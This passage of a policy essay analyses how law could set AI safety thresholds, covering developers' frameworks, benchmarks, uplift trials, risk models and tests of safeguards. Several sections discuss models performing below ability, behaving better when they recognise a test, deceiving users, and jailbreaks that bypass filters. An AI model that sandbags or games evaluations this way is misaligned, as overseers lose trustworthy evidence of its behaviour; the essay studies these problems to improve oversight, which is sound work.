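A developer that sets its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The May 2025 version still committed the company to pause training more capable models if it couldn't meet its own requirements. In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version, which removed the commitments to pause unilaterally.

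The earlier version already contained an exception under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer built an equally dangerous model without equivalent ones. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Such a standard depends on the least careful competitor, and if several companies adopt it, they could all lower their safeguards in turn without breaking a promise.

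A company can reasonably argue for dropping a unilateral pause. If one careful company stops and its rivals carry on, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence over how the technology develops. Stelling and colleagues also note that Anthropic explained its decision publicly and at length. Still, the pause was the part of the policy that would have hurt the company most, and outsiders could not enforce it. A law requiring every developer to pause at the same threshold would remove much of the concern about rivals, except for those in other countries.

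The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support the option of slowing down or pausing, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. Neither company has defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when it ends.

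xAI changed its framework with less explanation. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. In between, it released Grok 4, whose results on tests of cyberattack skills were above the thresholds in the draft, according to Stelling and colleagues. The company also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report their test results, although it had committed to sharing them.

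The final version was vaguer in other ways. In the draft, xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in the final version it said it "may notify" them. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. None of these changes broke SB 53, because it had not yet become law.

The wording of a developer's framework now has legal consequences, because SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. If a framework says the company will notify the authorities, the state can prove a breach by showing that it didn't, but it can't do so if the framework says only that the company may notify them. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones, which gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

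## Which indicators could the law name, and how well do they measure risk?

The indicators that are easiest for a legal threshold to use tend to be the least informative about harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three candidates. Training compute is simple to calculate but a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capabilities are a better proxy but take more work to test. Estimates of the risk itself are the most relevant, but they are still highly unreliable.

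Two other indicators fall between capabilities and risk estimates: uplift in trials with human participants, and the rate of incidents and near misses. Linking these indicators to harm from frontier AI depends mostly on expert judgement, unlike linking noise to hearing loss.

### Capability scores

A capability score is usually the share of tasks in a benchmark, or standard test set, that a model completes. Cybench, for example, has 40 hacking exercises. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) chose it for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* because it records how long the fastest human team took to solve each exercise. The times range from a few minutes to more than 24 hours, so a score gives some idea of how difficult a problem the model can handle.

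The score depends on how evaluators run the test. Murray and colleagues describe two evaluations from 2024. In the first, by Cybench's researchers, no model working without guidance solved a task that had taken people more than 11 minutes. In the second, American and British government institutes used their own scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and two others from the first evaluation, and all five could solve at least 11 of the 14 tasks that had taken people up to 32 minutes. GPT-4o would have exceeded a legal threshold of 20 minutes only in the second evaluation.

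A high score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. A model that solves a new task has the skill the task requires, but one that fails may have it too. The evaluators may not have tried hard enough to elicit the skill, or the model may have detected the test and performed below its ability.

Even an accurate score leaves out much of what determines risk. Koessler and colleagues mention how many malicious people would use the model, how able and willing they are to cause harm, and how well society has prepared. Two models with the same score would pose different risks if one were available to anyone and the other only to vetted hospitals.

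### Uplift in human trials

An uplift trial measures what people achieve with a model, so nobody has to guess whether a good test score means the model helps in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial on laboratory skills that could be misused.

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether they completed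 three tasks that together model the production of a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, the rate with AI could plausibly be between 1.6 and 17 per cent.

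The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. Three more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.38. If the models had really doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than half the time. Detecting a doubling four times out of five would have required at least 250 people in each group.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of five tasks, the three above plus pipetting and measuring RNA, in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 per cent. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) This estimate uses more of the data, but its interval still includes anything from a moderate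 hindrance to a large benefit.

Other results suggest that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

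Suppose a law required stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubled novices' success rate. With these results, a regulator could not prove that a model had reached the threshold, and a developer could not prove that its model was below it, because the interval extends to 2.62. The outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof, as it did with benzene.

The result also depends on the participants, most of whom were undergraduates, and on the eight weeks they had. A trained biologist might benefit less from basic instructions and more from advanced advice, and a determined group could keep trying for years. The trial also did not measure how many people would want to attempt an attack.

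The measured increase also depends on the baseline. Koessler and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether to compare a new model with a world without AI or with the models already available. If each model is compared with last year's, each increase might be small even if the total over several years is large. They also recommend expressing increases in absolute terms. Raising a success rate from 40 to 60 per cent or from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent gives the same ratio of 1.5, but the first produces a hundred times as many additional successes.

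### Incidents and near misses

Incidents show what happens when people use a model outside a test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends a system for reporting adverse events, since even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent all of them. Such reports could show regulators which harms they can address under existing law and where they need new powers.

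To turn incident reports into an indicator, a regulator must divide the number of incidents by the amount of use. Suppose one developer reports 12 serious incidents in 100 million conversations and another reports four in 10 million. The second reports fewer incidents, but its rate is more than three times as high. The rates are comparable only if both developers define serious incidents in the same way and look equally hard for them. If the law set a maximum rate, a developer could meet it by monitoring its users less. A rise in reported incidents is therefore a better reason to investigate than to impose an automatic penalty.

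Catastrophes are too rare to count in this way. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), researchers at SaferAI note that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI. They make a partial exception for biological weapons, where the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the risk. But if attacks happen independently and at a constant rate, ten years without one is evidence only that the rate is below about 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. The limit also comes from a period when potential attackers had less capable models.

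Near misses are more common than catastrophes, and developers can count some of them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring how many interactions a month involve a successful jailbreak. This number would indicate catastrophic risk if jailbreaks and catastrophes rose and fell together. They might not, since many people jailbreak models out of curiosity, and one competent attacker could pose more risk than thousands of them.

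### From a test score to a probability of harm

SaferAI has tried to connect capability scores with harm. In the method that Murray and colleagues describe, analysts choose a scenario, divide it into steps, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose indicators such as benchmark scores, ask experts how each score would change the estimates, and combine the results. For cyberattacks, the calculation is:

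expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The earlier pilot study by Murray and colleagues used a scenario in which a criminal group sends carefully targeted emails to staff at a large American company, gets into its systems, installs malware, and steals data or demands a ransom. The study covered only the malware step, where professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25 per cent.

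Seven cybersecurity experts then considered five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest a model could solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model. They gave an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups, and revised it. The table shows the range of revised estimates for the first four tasks.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
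|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29 per cent | 25.5–30 per cent |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45 per cent | 27–28 per cent |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32–45 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 55–60 per cent | 33 per cent |

The researchers averaged the experts' estimates, leaving out two experts who had misunderstood the question. They put the chance of success at 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve all of Cybench.

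The two groups had seen the same information but disagreed about what it meant. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard problems. Group B thought competition exercises are well-defined, isolated puzzles, whereas real malware must handle many connected problems at once. More exercises of the same kind would not settle this disagreement. The researchers suggest uplift studies as a more direct test.

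Human solving time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. In group A, estimates for Unbreakable were no higher than those for Network Tools, although the fastest team took almost three times as long to solve Unbreakable. One expert thought Unbreakable was more tedious than creative, and that a model able to solve Network Tools would be more useful to the attackers.

The disagreement carries over into the estimate of damage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten groups each make five attempts a year, that 20 per cent get into the company's systems, that 40 per cent of those who install malware achieve their aim, and that a successful attack costs $50 million. With the baseline of 25 per cent for the malware step, the expected damage is:

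10 × 5 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 × $50 million = $50 million a year

The estimate is $66 million using group B's 33 per cent for a model that can solve Just Another Pickle Jail, and $120 million using 60 per cent, the highest figure in group A. A legal limit of $100 million would therefore permit the model under group B's figure but prohibit it under group A's highest. The estimate would also double if AI let each attacking group make ten attempts instead of five, however good the malware was.

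SaferAI later built nine complete models of cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine. None of the four factors in the formula was the main cause across all the scenarios. Nine human experts provided estimates for one scenario, and the researchers also tested language models in the role of experts. The language models mostly agreed with the human experts on probabilities, but often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers.

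Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They publish the figures so that other experts can identify which number they disagree with, which is harder when a risk is rated "moderate". Numerical forecasts can also be visibly wrong. If a model predicted ten times as much damage and losses stayed the same, its developers would have to revise it. Smaller errors would be hard to detect, because losses from cybercrime rise and fall for many reasons besides AI.

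### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model requires additional safety measures. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might prohibit a model from raising the annual chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion by more than one percentage point.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. Such thresholds are defined by the harm to society instead of a proxy for it, and they allow the same standard for different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company that sets its limit in advance can't decide after seeing the results that the risk was acceptable all along. Risk thresholds also leave developers free to find better safeguards, a freedom that supporters of general duties consider important.

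The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, as SaferAI's work shows. A strict threshold also gives the developer a reason to produce a low estimate, which the uncertainty makes easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest that manipulation would be harder if separate assessors each estimated one stage of a scenario, without judging the overall risk. Regulators could also check the developer's estimates or make their own.

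Choosing the threshold is also difficult, because other industries have no single standard that a legislator could copy. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year across industries and countries, a 100,000-fold difference.

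A numerical risk threshold also means little without a defined scope. If it covered only harm within 12 months of release, a developer could leave a biological weapon that took two years to build out of its risk estimate. If it applied to each type of attack separately, the combined risk could be several times the limit.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Until risk estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform these decisions but not determine them. This approach is sensible because a regulator can repeat a capability test but not an expert's intuition about risk. It also requires an explanation of the risk each capability threshold is meant to prevent, or nobody can tell whether the threshold is too high.

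### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

A capability threshold identifies when a developer needs better safeguards, but not how good they must be. Campos and colleagues therefore pair each risk indicator with a control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. Otherwise the developer must pause development until it does.

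Both thresholds follow from a risk tolerance, the level of risk that developers must not exceed. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, its developer must protect it against theft to a specified level, which keeps the chance of the model causing more than $500 million in damage below 1 per cent a year. They acknowledge that current methods can't establish such links between thresholds and risk well.

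The three quantities depend on one another. Suppose a model without safeguards would create a 10 per cent annual chance of a major attack, and the tolerance is 1 per cent. If risk falls in proportion to the share of attacks that the safeguards stop, they must stop at least 90 per cent. If a more capable model raises the chance to 25 per cent, they must stop at least 96 per cent. Safeguards that still stopped only 90 per cent would leave a risk of 2.5 per cent.

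The calculation assumes that attackers who fail once give up. If they can try again with a different prompt, safeguards that stop 96 per cent of attempts may stop a much smaller share of attackers. A control indicator therefore has to use the same unit as the risk estimate, whether that is attempts, attackers or completed attacks.

Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures. They want each developer to set and publish its own tolerance until then. Stelling and colleagues used the same concepts to grade safety frameworks. They expect a developer to justify each pair of thresholds by using a risk model to show why the remaining risk would be below its tolerance.

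### Statistical certificates and the zero-failure bound

The simplest way to put a limit on a failure rate is to run many tests and observe no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For small rates it is approximately:

p = 3/n

Three hundred tests without a failure support a failure rate below about 1 per cent. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent. To support a rate below one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

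This is a useful check on claims about safeguards, and a regulator can do it on paper. But the tests must be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred slightly reworded versions of one prompt are closer to a single test than to 300. Attackers also search for prompts that work, then share and reuse them, so a safeguard can be easy to bypass even if it very rarely fails in random tests.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a more elaborate certificate for high-risk AI. A public authority first decides the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs the system must handle. For a car's automatic braking system, the range might include glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise in the camera.

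The developer then takes correctly classified images, varies each one at random within that range, and records how confident the system is in the most likely wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, the developer can use the curve to calculate the probability that the system would choose a wrong answer. The developer averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error. The test doesn't require access to the system's internal workings, so an outside body could repeat it.

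The method uses a bell curve to estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample, so the estimate is only as accurate as the curve. A curve that fits most of the data is likely to be wrong about extremely rare events. In small networks where researchers could calculate the exact answer, the method's error was below 1 per cent. In a test on language, it estimated 94.44 per cent when the correct figure was 94.61. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small, but it is more than a million times the failure rate that Levy and Perl borrow from aviation, one in a billion per hour.

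The margin for sampling error is also a problem at such low rates. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. For a margin of one in a billion and 99 per cent confidence, the number of samples is:

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10^−9)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18

At a million samples a second, this would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure bound would require about 4.6 billion tests for the same rate and confidence, which might be possible in a simulator.

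The certificate has more basic limits for frontier AI. When researchers add random typing errors to a language model's input, the confidence values often don't follow a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. The method covers accidental failures but not deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and leave certifying a real one to future work.

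Their division of responsibilities is easier to adopt than their statistics. The authority publicly decides how much failure is acceptable, and the developer produces evidence that anyone can check against that figure. British noise law works in much the same way, but under the EU code the developer both decides what is acceptable and produces the evidence.

### How indicators age

Benchmarks become less informative as models improve, whereas decibels keep their meaning because human ears don't change much. Once models solve all 40 Cybench tasks, a model slightly above that level and one far above it both score 100 per cent. The test is then like a sound meter that stops at 85 dB(A), which can show that a workshop is too loud but not whether it is dangerously loud.

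A saturated benchmark can still trigger a basic safeguard that every advanced AI model should have, but not a stronger one meant only for the most dangerous models. SaferAI's nine risk models have the same limit, because their scale ends where AI can reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks they use. The estimated damage at that point is much higher than for the systems of late 2025, but the risk models can't distinguish among more capable systems.

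Benchmarks can also become easier without any change in the tasks. If the answers appear in a model's training data, the model may repeat them without having the skill being tested. Better scaffolding also raises scores, as it did for GPT-4o, although in that case the higher score was probably closer to what an attacker could achieve.

Results from human trials go out of date in another way. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and developers have since released more capable models. Requiring a similar trial before every release would delay each model by months, but a law that accepted results from an earlier model would rely on evidence about a different product.

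A risk estimate based on a model's score can go out of date even if the score stays the same. Murray and colleagues intend their link between scores and risk to remain usable as models improve, but a score that implied a serious threat in 2025 might later imply a smaller one if companies have repaired the weaknesses that such a model could find, or a larger one if many more criminals have learned to use AI.

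Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that policymakers be able to replace an indicator as well as change the number attached to it. This is a strong argument against naming a benchmark in a statute. OSHA took nearly eight years on average to complete a workplace standard, and few AI benchmarks are likely to stay informative for that long.

### Can benchmarks support regulation at all?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks can't support regulation, however often regulators update them. The paper compares AI tests with car crash tests. Engineers understand the physical causes of crash damage, so they know that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at a lower speed. No comparable theory explains why an AI model behaves as it does, so good behaviour on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another.

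They tested this with 160 dangerous requests from an existing safety benchmark, covering subjects such as drug smuggling and self-harm. They wrote 20 versions of each, changing only things like capital letters, punctuation and the introductory sentence. They gave every version to 11 models, which produced 35,200 responses, and had another AI model judge whether each response was a refusal. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 per cent between the best and worst versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by 20 per cent.

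Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that approval based on benchmarks "will falsely certify unsafe systems". Their experiment is good evidence against certifying a model from a single score. If the pass mark were 90 per cent, a model that scored between 80 and 100 per cent depending on punctuation could pass or fail by luck, and its developer could choose the punctuation that produced a pass.

It is weaker evidence against benchmarks in general, because the models had roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters and were not frontier systems, and for the typical model only 11 of 45 pairs of prompt versions differed significantly. Since the variation can be measured, a regulator could require many versions of each prompt and use the worst result. An untested version could still produce a worse result, but the score would be harder to manipulate.

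The experiment also measured how reliably models refuse, which is different from what they can do. A law can treat a high capability score as a warning without treating a low score as proof of safety. If a model can break into a well-defended system, the developer needs strong safeguards even if nobody can explain how the model does it. The objection still applies to models below the threshold, since an evaluator may have missed what they can do.

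Stanovsky and colleagues would regulate uses of AI instead of relying on test scores. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would require human oversight and audits of real-world results, while lower-risk uses would need clear warnings. This seems reasonable for a hospital, and Levy and Perl's certificate might complement it. (Gadi Perl is an author of both proposals.) But the plan does little about someone who uses a general-purpose model to attack a power grid, because the attacker would be the only person overseeing that use.

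## Can the law require proof that a safety measure works?

A regulator can learn from a high capability score that a model needs safeguards, but not whether the safeguards work. That requires measuring the intervention effect, which is the difference the safeguards make. The EU code lets developers describe this effect in words, but a stricter law could require a figure, or even a minimum. The figure is easy to calculate, but knowing whether it holds outside the test is much harder.

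### A filter tested on 200 requests

Suppose a developer wants to know how well a filter stops its model from helping with fraud. It first states which cases the result should apply to, such as requests for help with fraud on its public chat service. It draws 200 of these requests at random and runs each one once with the filter off and once with it on. It keeps everything else the same, including the model version and how it grades the answers. The model gives 40 harmful answers without the filter and 4 with it.

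The failure rate falls from 20 to 2 per cent, an absolute reduction of 18 percentage points and a relative reduction of 90 per cent (18/20). A regulator needs both figures. If another developer's model gave 4 harmful answers without a filter and 2 with one, the relative reduction would be 50 per cent, although this model ends up with half as many failures as the first. Under a law that required a 90 per cent reduction, the model with the better result would fail. Developers would also have a reason to compare their safeguards with an unusually unsafe version of the model.

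The result also depends on chance. If we treat the two runs as separate samples, the 95 per cent interval is about 12 to 24 percentage points for the absolute reduction and about 73 to 96 per cent for the relative one. The filter clearly has an effect, but a test with 200 requests can't establish that it meets a 90 per cent minimum. As with uplift trials, the law would have to specify whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval must reach the minimum.

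Even a precise figure for a filter's effect applies only to the kinds of requests in the sample. Suppose the filter prevents 90 per cent of harmful answers to undisguised requests, but only 30 per cent of those to disguised ones. If half of the harmful requests in real use are disguised, and the model would otherwise answer both kinds equally often, the overall reduction is 60 per cent. The people who disguise their requests may also be the ones most likely to do serious harm.

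The figure also measures the risk per request rather than per person. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer, compared with 89 per cent without the filter. After 50 attempts the chance would be 64 per cent. The filter would deter a casual user much better than a persistent one. The count also treats all harmful answers as equally bad, although the four that remain could be the most dangerous.

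A filter that blocked everything would score 100 per cent, so the developer also needs to run harmless requests, such as questions from people who want to avoid fraud, and report how many more of them the model now refuses. To check whether the effect lasts, the developer has to repeat the test after updating the model and again after users have had time to adapt to the filter.

### Hearing protectors in the laboratory and at work

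Regulators have dealt with this problem before, with hearing protectors. American law requires every protector to carry a Noise Reduction Rating, which states its effect in decibels. *Personal attenuation ratings versus derated noise reduction ratings for hearing protection devices* (Murphy, Gong and Karch, 2022) describes the test. A laboratory measures the quietest sounds that ten people can hear with and without the protector, which an experimenter fits for them. To be cautious, the rating is the average reduction minus two standard deviations and a further 3 dB, so nearly everyone should get at least the protection on the label.

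In practice, many workers get far less protection. NIOSH's *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998), by the US government's workplace health research institute, cites two field studies from the late 1970s and early 1980s in which earplugs provided less than half the noise reduction measured in the laboratory. Many later studies tested workers who wore their protectors as they did on the job, and the laboratory ratings exceeded these results by 140 to 2,000 per cent. Even at the lower end, a plug that delivers 10 dB would have a rating of 24 dB. The laboratory figure may be accurate when an expert fits the plug, but workers fit their own.

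OSHA told its inspectors in 1983 to halve the rating for some purposes. OSHA (2021) explains the current calculation in a letter to an earplug company. When an inspector measures noise in dB(A), 7 dB comes off the rating first, because the rating was designed for a different weighting of the noise. The inspector then halves what is left. For a protector rated at 29 dB and an average exposure of 100 dB(A) over eight hours:

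(29 − 7) / 2 = 11 dB

100 − 11 = 89 dB(A)

This is just under the American limit of 90 dB(A). Without the halving, the estimate would be 78 dB(A).

NIOSH recommends a different discount for each type of protector, because earmuffs are easier to wear correctly than earplugs. It takes 25 per cent off the rating for earmuffs, 50 per cent for foam and other earplugs that the wearer shapes, and 70 per cent for all others, and then subtracts the 7 dB. The table applies each method to the same rating and exposure.

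| Method | Estimated reduction | Estimated level at the ear |
|---|---|---|
| Label rating, minus 7 dB | 22 dB | 78 dB(A) |
| OSHA, halved | 11 dB | 89 dB(A) |
| NIOSH, earmuffs | 14.75 dB | 85.25 dB(A) |
| NIOSH, foam earplugs | 7.5 dB | 92.5 dB(A) |
| NIOSH, other earplugs | 1.7 dB | 98.3 dB(A) |

A foam earplug with this rating therefore keeps the worker below 90 dB(A) by OSHA's method but not by NIOSH's. Other countries apply their own discounts. Britain subtracts 4 dB from a European rating that laboratories calculate differently.

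OSHA uses the halved figure when considering whether an employer should make the workplace itself quieter, and the unhalved rating when checking whether the protectors are adequate under the employer's hearing programme. The same earplug can therefore count for 11 dB in the first decision and 22 dB in the second. It makes some sense to demand stronger evidence before an employer may rely on earplugs instead of quieter machines, even though the two figures look inconsistent.

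A discount can correct an average but not an individual result. Murphy and colleagues reanalysed four studies that measured the protection individual workers and military recruits got from their earplugs, and found that discounted ratings failed to predict most of the results accurately. In the largest study, of 1,996 factory workers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, about 53 per cent either missed their target at the first test or visibly fitted their earplugs wrongly. Individual training improved protection dramatically across the four studies. (Some of the improvement in Jiangsu may have been chance, because workers who had an unusually bad first test would tend to do better at the second anyway.)

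Employers can now buy equipment that measures how much protection each worker gets. But according to OSHA, an employer who relied on this measurement instead of a method listed in the noise standard would break the law. In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed updating the laboratory test for the label, and twelve years later OSHA wasn't sure what had become of the proposal. So a law that names a method of measurement can keep it in use long after a better one is available.

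### Training methods for ten AI failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to measure the effects of interventions in AI. An alignment failure is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users want. The study covered ten kinds, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), revealing private information and complying with jailbreaks. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce each failure in small models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents could not see the test questions or train the small models on a stronger model's answers.

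For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The measure of success on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect score that the training closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

In the invented fraud example, the model's safe answers rose from 80 to 98 per cent of the total, which closed 0.18/0.20 = 90 per cent of the gap to 100 per cent. This share is the same as the relative reduction in failures, so it has the same drawbacks.

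Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which penalises unevenness. If a method closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third, the ordinary average would be 63 per cent but the geometric mean only 43. A method that achieved nothing on one benchmark would score zero overall. This sensibly discourages methods that fix one version of a problem and ignore the others.

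The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. On deception they averaged 85 per cent across several runs, while methods proposed by six experienced human researchers averaged 20 per cent. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, so the comparison favours the agents. The agents' scores are also somewhat too high, because each winning method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

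Results on tests that the agents had not optimised for therefore matter more. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another and a judge scores the result. The trained models did better in almost every comparison, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A law that measured a safeguard with one named test could easily have the same problem.

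### What else the training changed

Chen and colleagues checked for side effects by testing general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method if the 95 per cent interval for the trained model's score on any of the three tests was entirely below the original model's.

This check is lenient because each test has only 200 to 300 questions, so a score could drop by about 11 points without failing. Scores for following instructions fell after all ten winning methods, and five of them saw drops of between 9.5 and 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". Anthropic is less careful in its summary, writing that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

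None of the ten drops was large enough to be conclusive by itself, but together they are hard to dismiss. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about one time in 1,000. The real odds are less extreme, because the tests shared the same questions and some of the same original models. A developer could comply with a legal requirement of "no significant loss of capability" by using a test too small to detect one. To prevent this, the law would have to limit how large a loss the test could miss.

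The researchers did not test whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks, which is a serious gap because developers often keep training their models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also reports that an automated system reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias. Both studies come from an Anthropic fellowship programme, so independent researchers should repeat them, and the code both teams have published will help.

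### When a model recognises the test

Unlike an earplug, a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Training could then improve the test result either by making the model more honest or by making it better at detecting tests.

Suppose a model deceives people in 20 per cent of cases when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. Before training it recognises 10 per cent of tests, so researchers observe deception in 18 per cent of tests. If training raises its recognition rate to 80 per cent and changes nothing else, they observe deception in 4 per cent. Measured deception falls by 78 per cent, but the model deceives real users as often as before.

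Researchers can look for signs that a model recognises a test, both before and after training, for example in the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such signs proves little. More realistic tests also help, but they become harder to make as models improve.

In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise a test or to refuse harmless requests. One experiment used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed training data for it and tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65 per cent of the gap in a Petri audit, while the version that Anthropic released closed 72 per cent.

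That is a striking result for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had used Petri scores to choose among its solutions, so Petri was not an independent check as it had been in the earlier experiments on small models. The 65 per cent is therefore weaker evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

### Guidance on evaluating safeguards

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published guidance for developers on testing their safeguards against misuse. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps:

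1. State what the safeguards must achieve, ideally including which attackers they are meant to stop.
2. Describe the safeguards, such as filters, limits on who can use the model, and ways to keep both effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders either collect some of it or assess it.
4. Plan to reassess them regularly, because new jailbreaks appear.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

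These steps include several parts of a good measurement. The first defines the cases that the result should apply to, and the fourth checks whether the effect lasts. But AISI sets no minimum effect, and none of the five steps is specifically about side effects. A law that copied the steps unchanged would create a management-based duty, which a developer could meet with a weak safeguard. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example safety case for such safeguards, which shows developers more clearly what the explanation should contain.

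METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as sample text for developers who need a safety framework under the EU code. Under the sample text, the developer of a model that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons must verify that "thousands of hours of red-teaming cannot discover a universal jailbreak". In red-teaming, testers try to get around the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a way around them that works on many different requests.

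This criterion measures how much effort an attack takes instead of what share of requests fail, so it deals better with persistent attackers. But it also has statistical limits. By the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound, 3,000 hours without a discovery would support only a discovery rate below about one per 1,000 hours. Equally skilled outsiders who spent a combined 10,000 hours might still make as many as ten discoveries.

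Existing guidance is less strict about AI tests than American noise law is about sound meters. According to OSHA's technical manual, an inspector can base a citation on a noise reading only if the meter was fully calibrated within the past 12 months and the inspector checked it before and after use. An AI evaluator could similarly check a test by running it on a model with a known failure rate. If that model later appeared safer, the evaluator would know that the grading had changed.

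### The case for and against a required number

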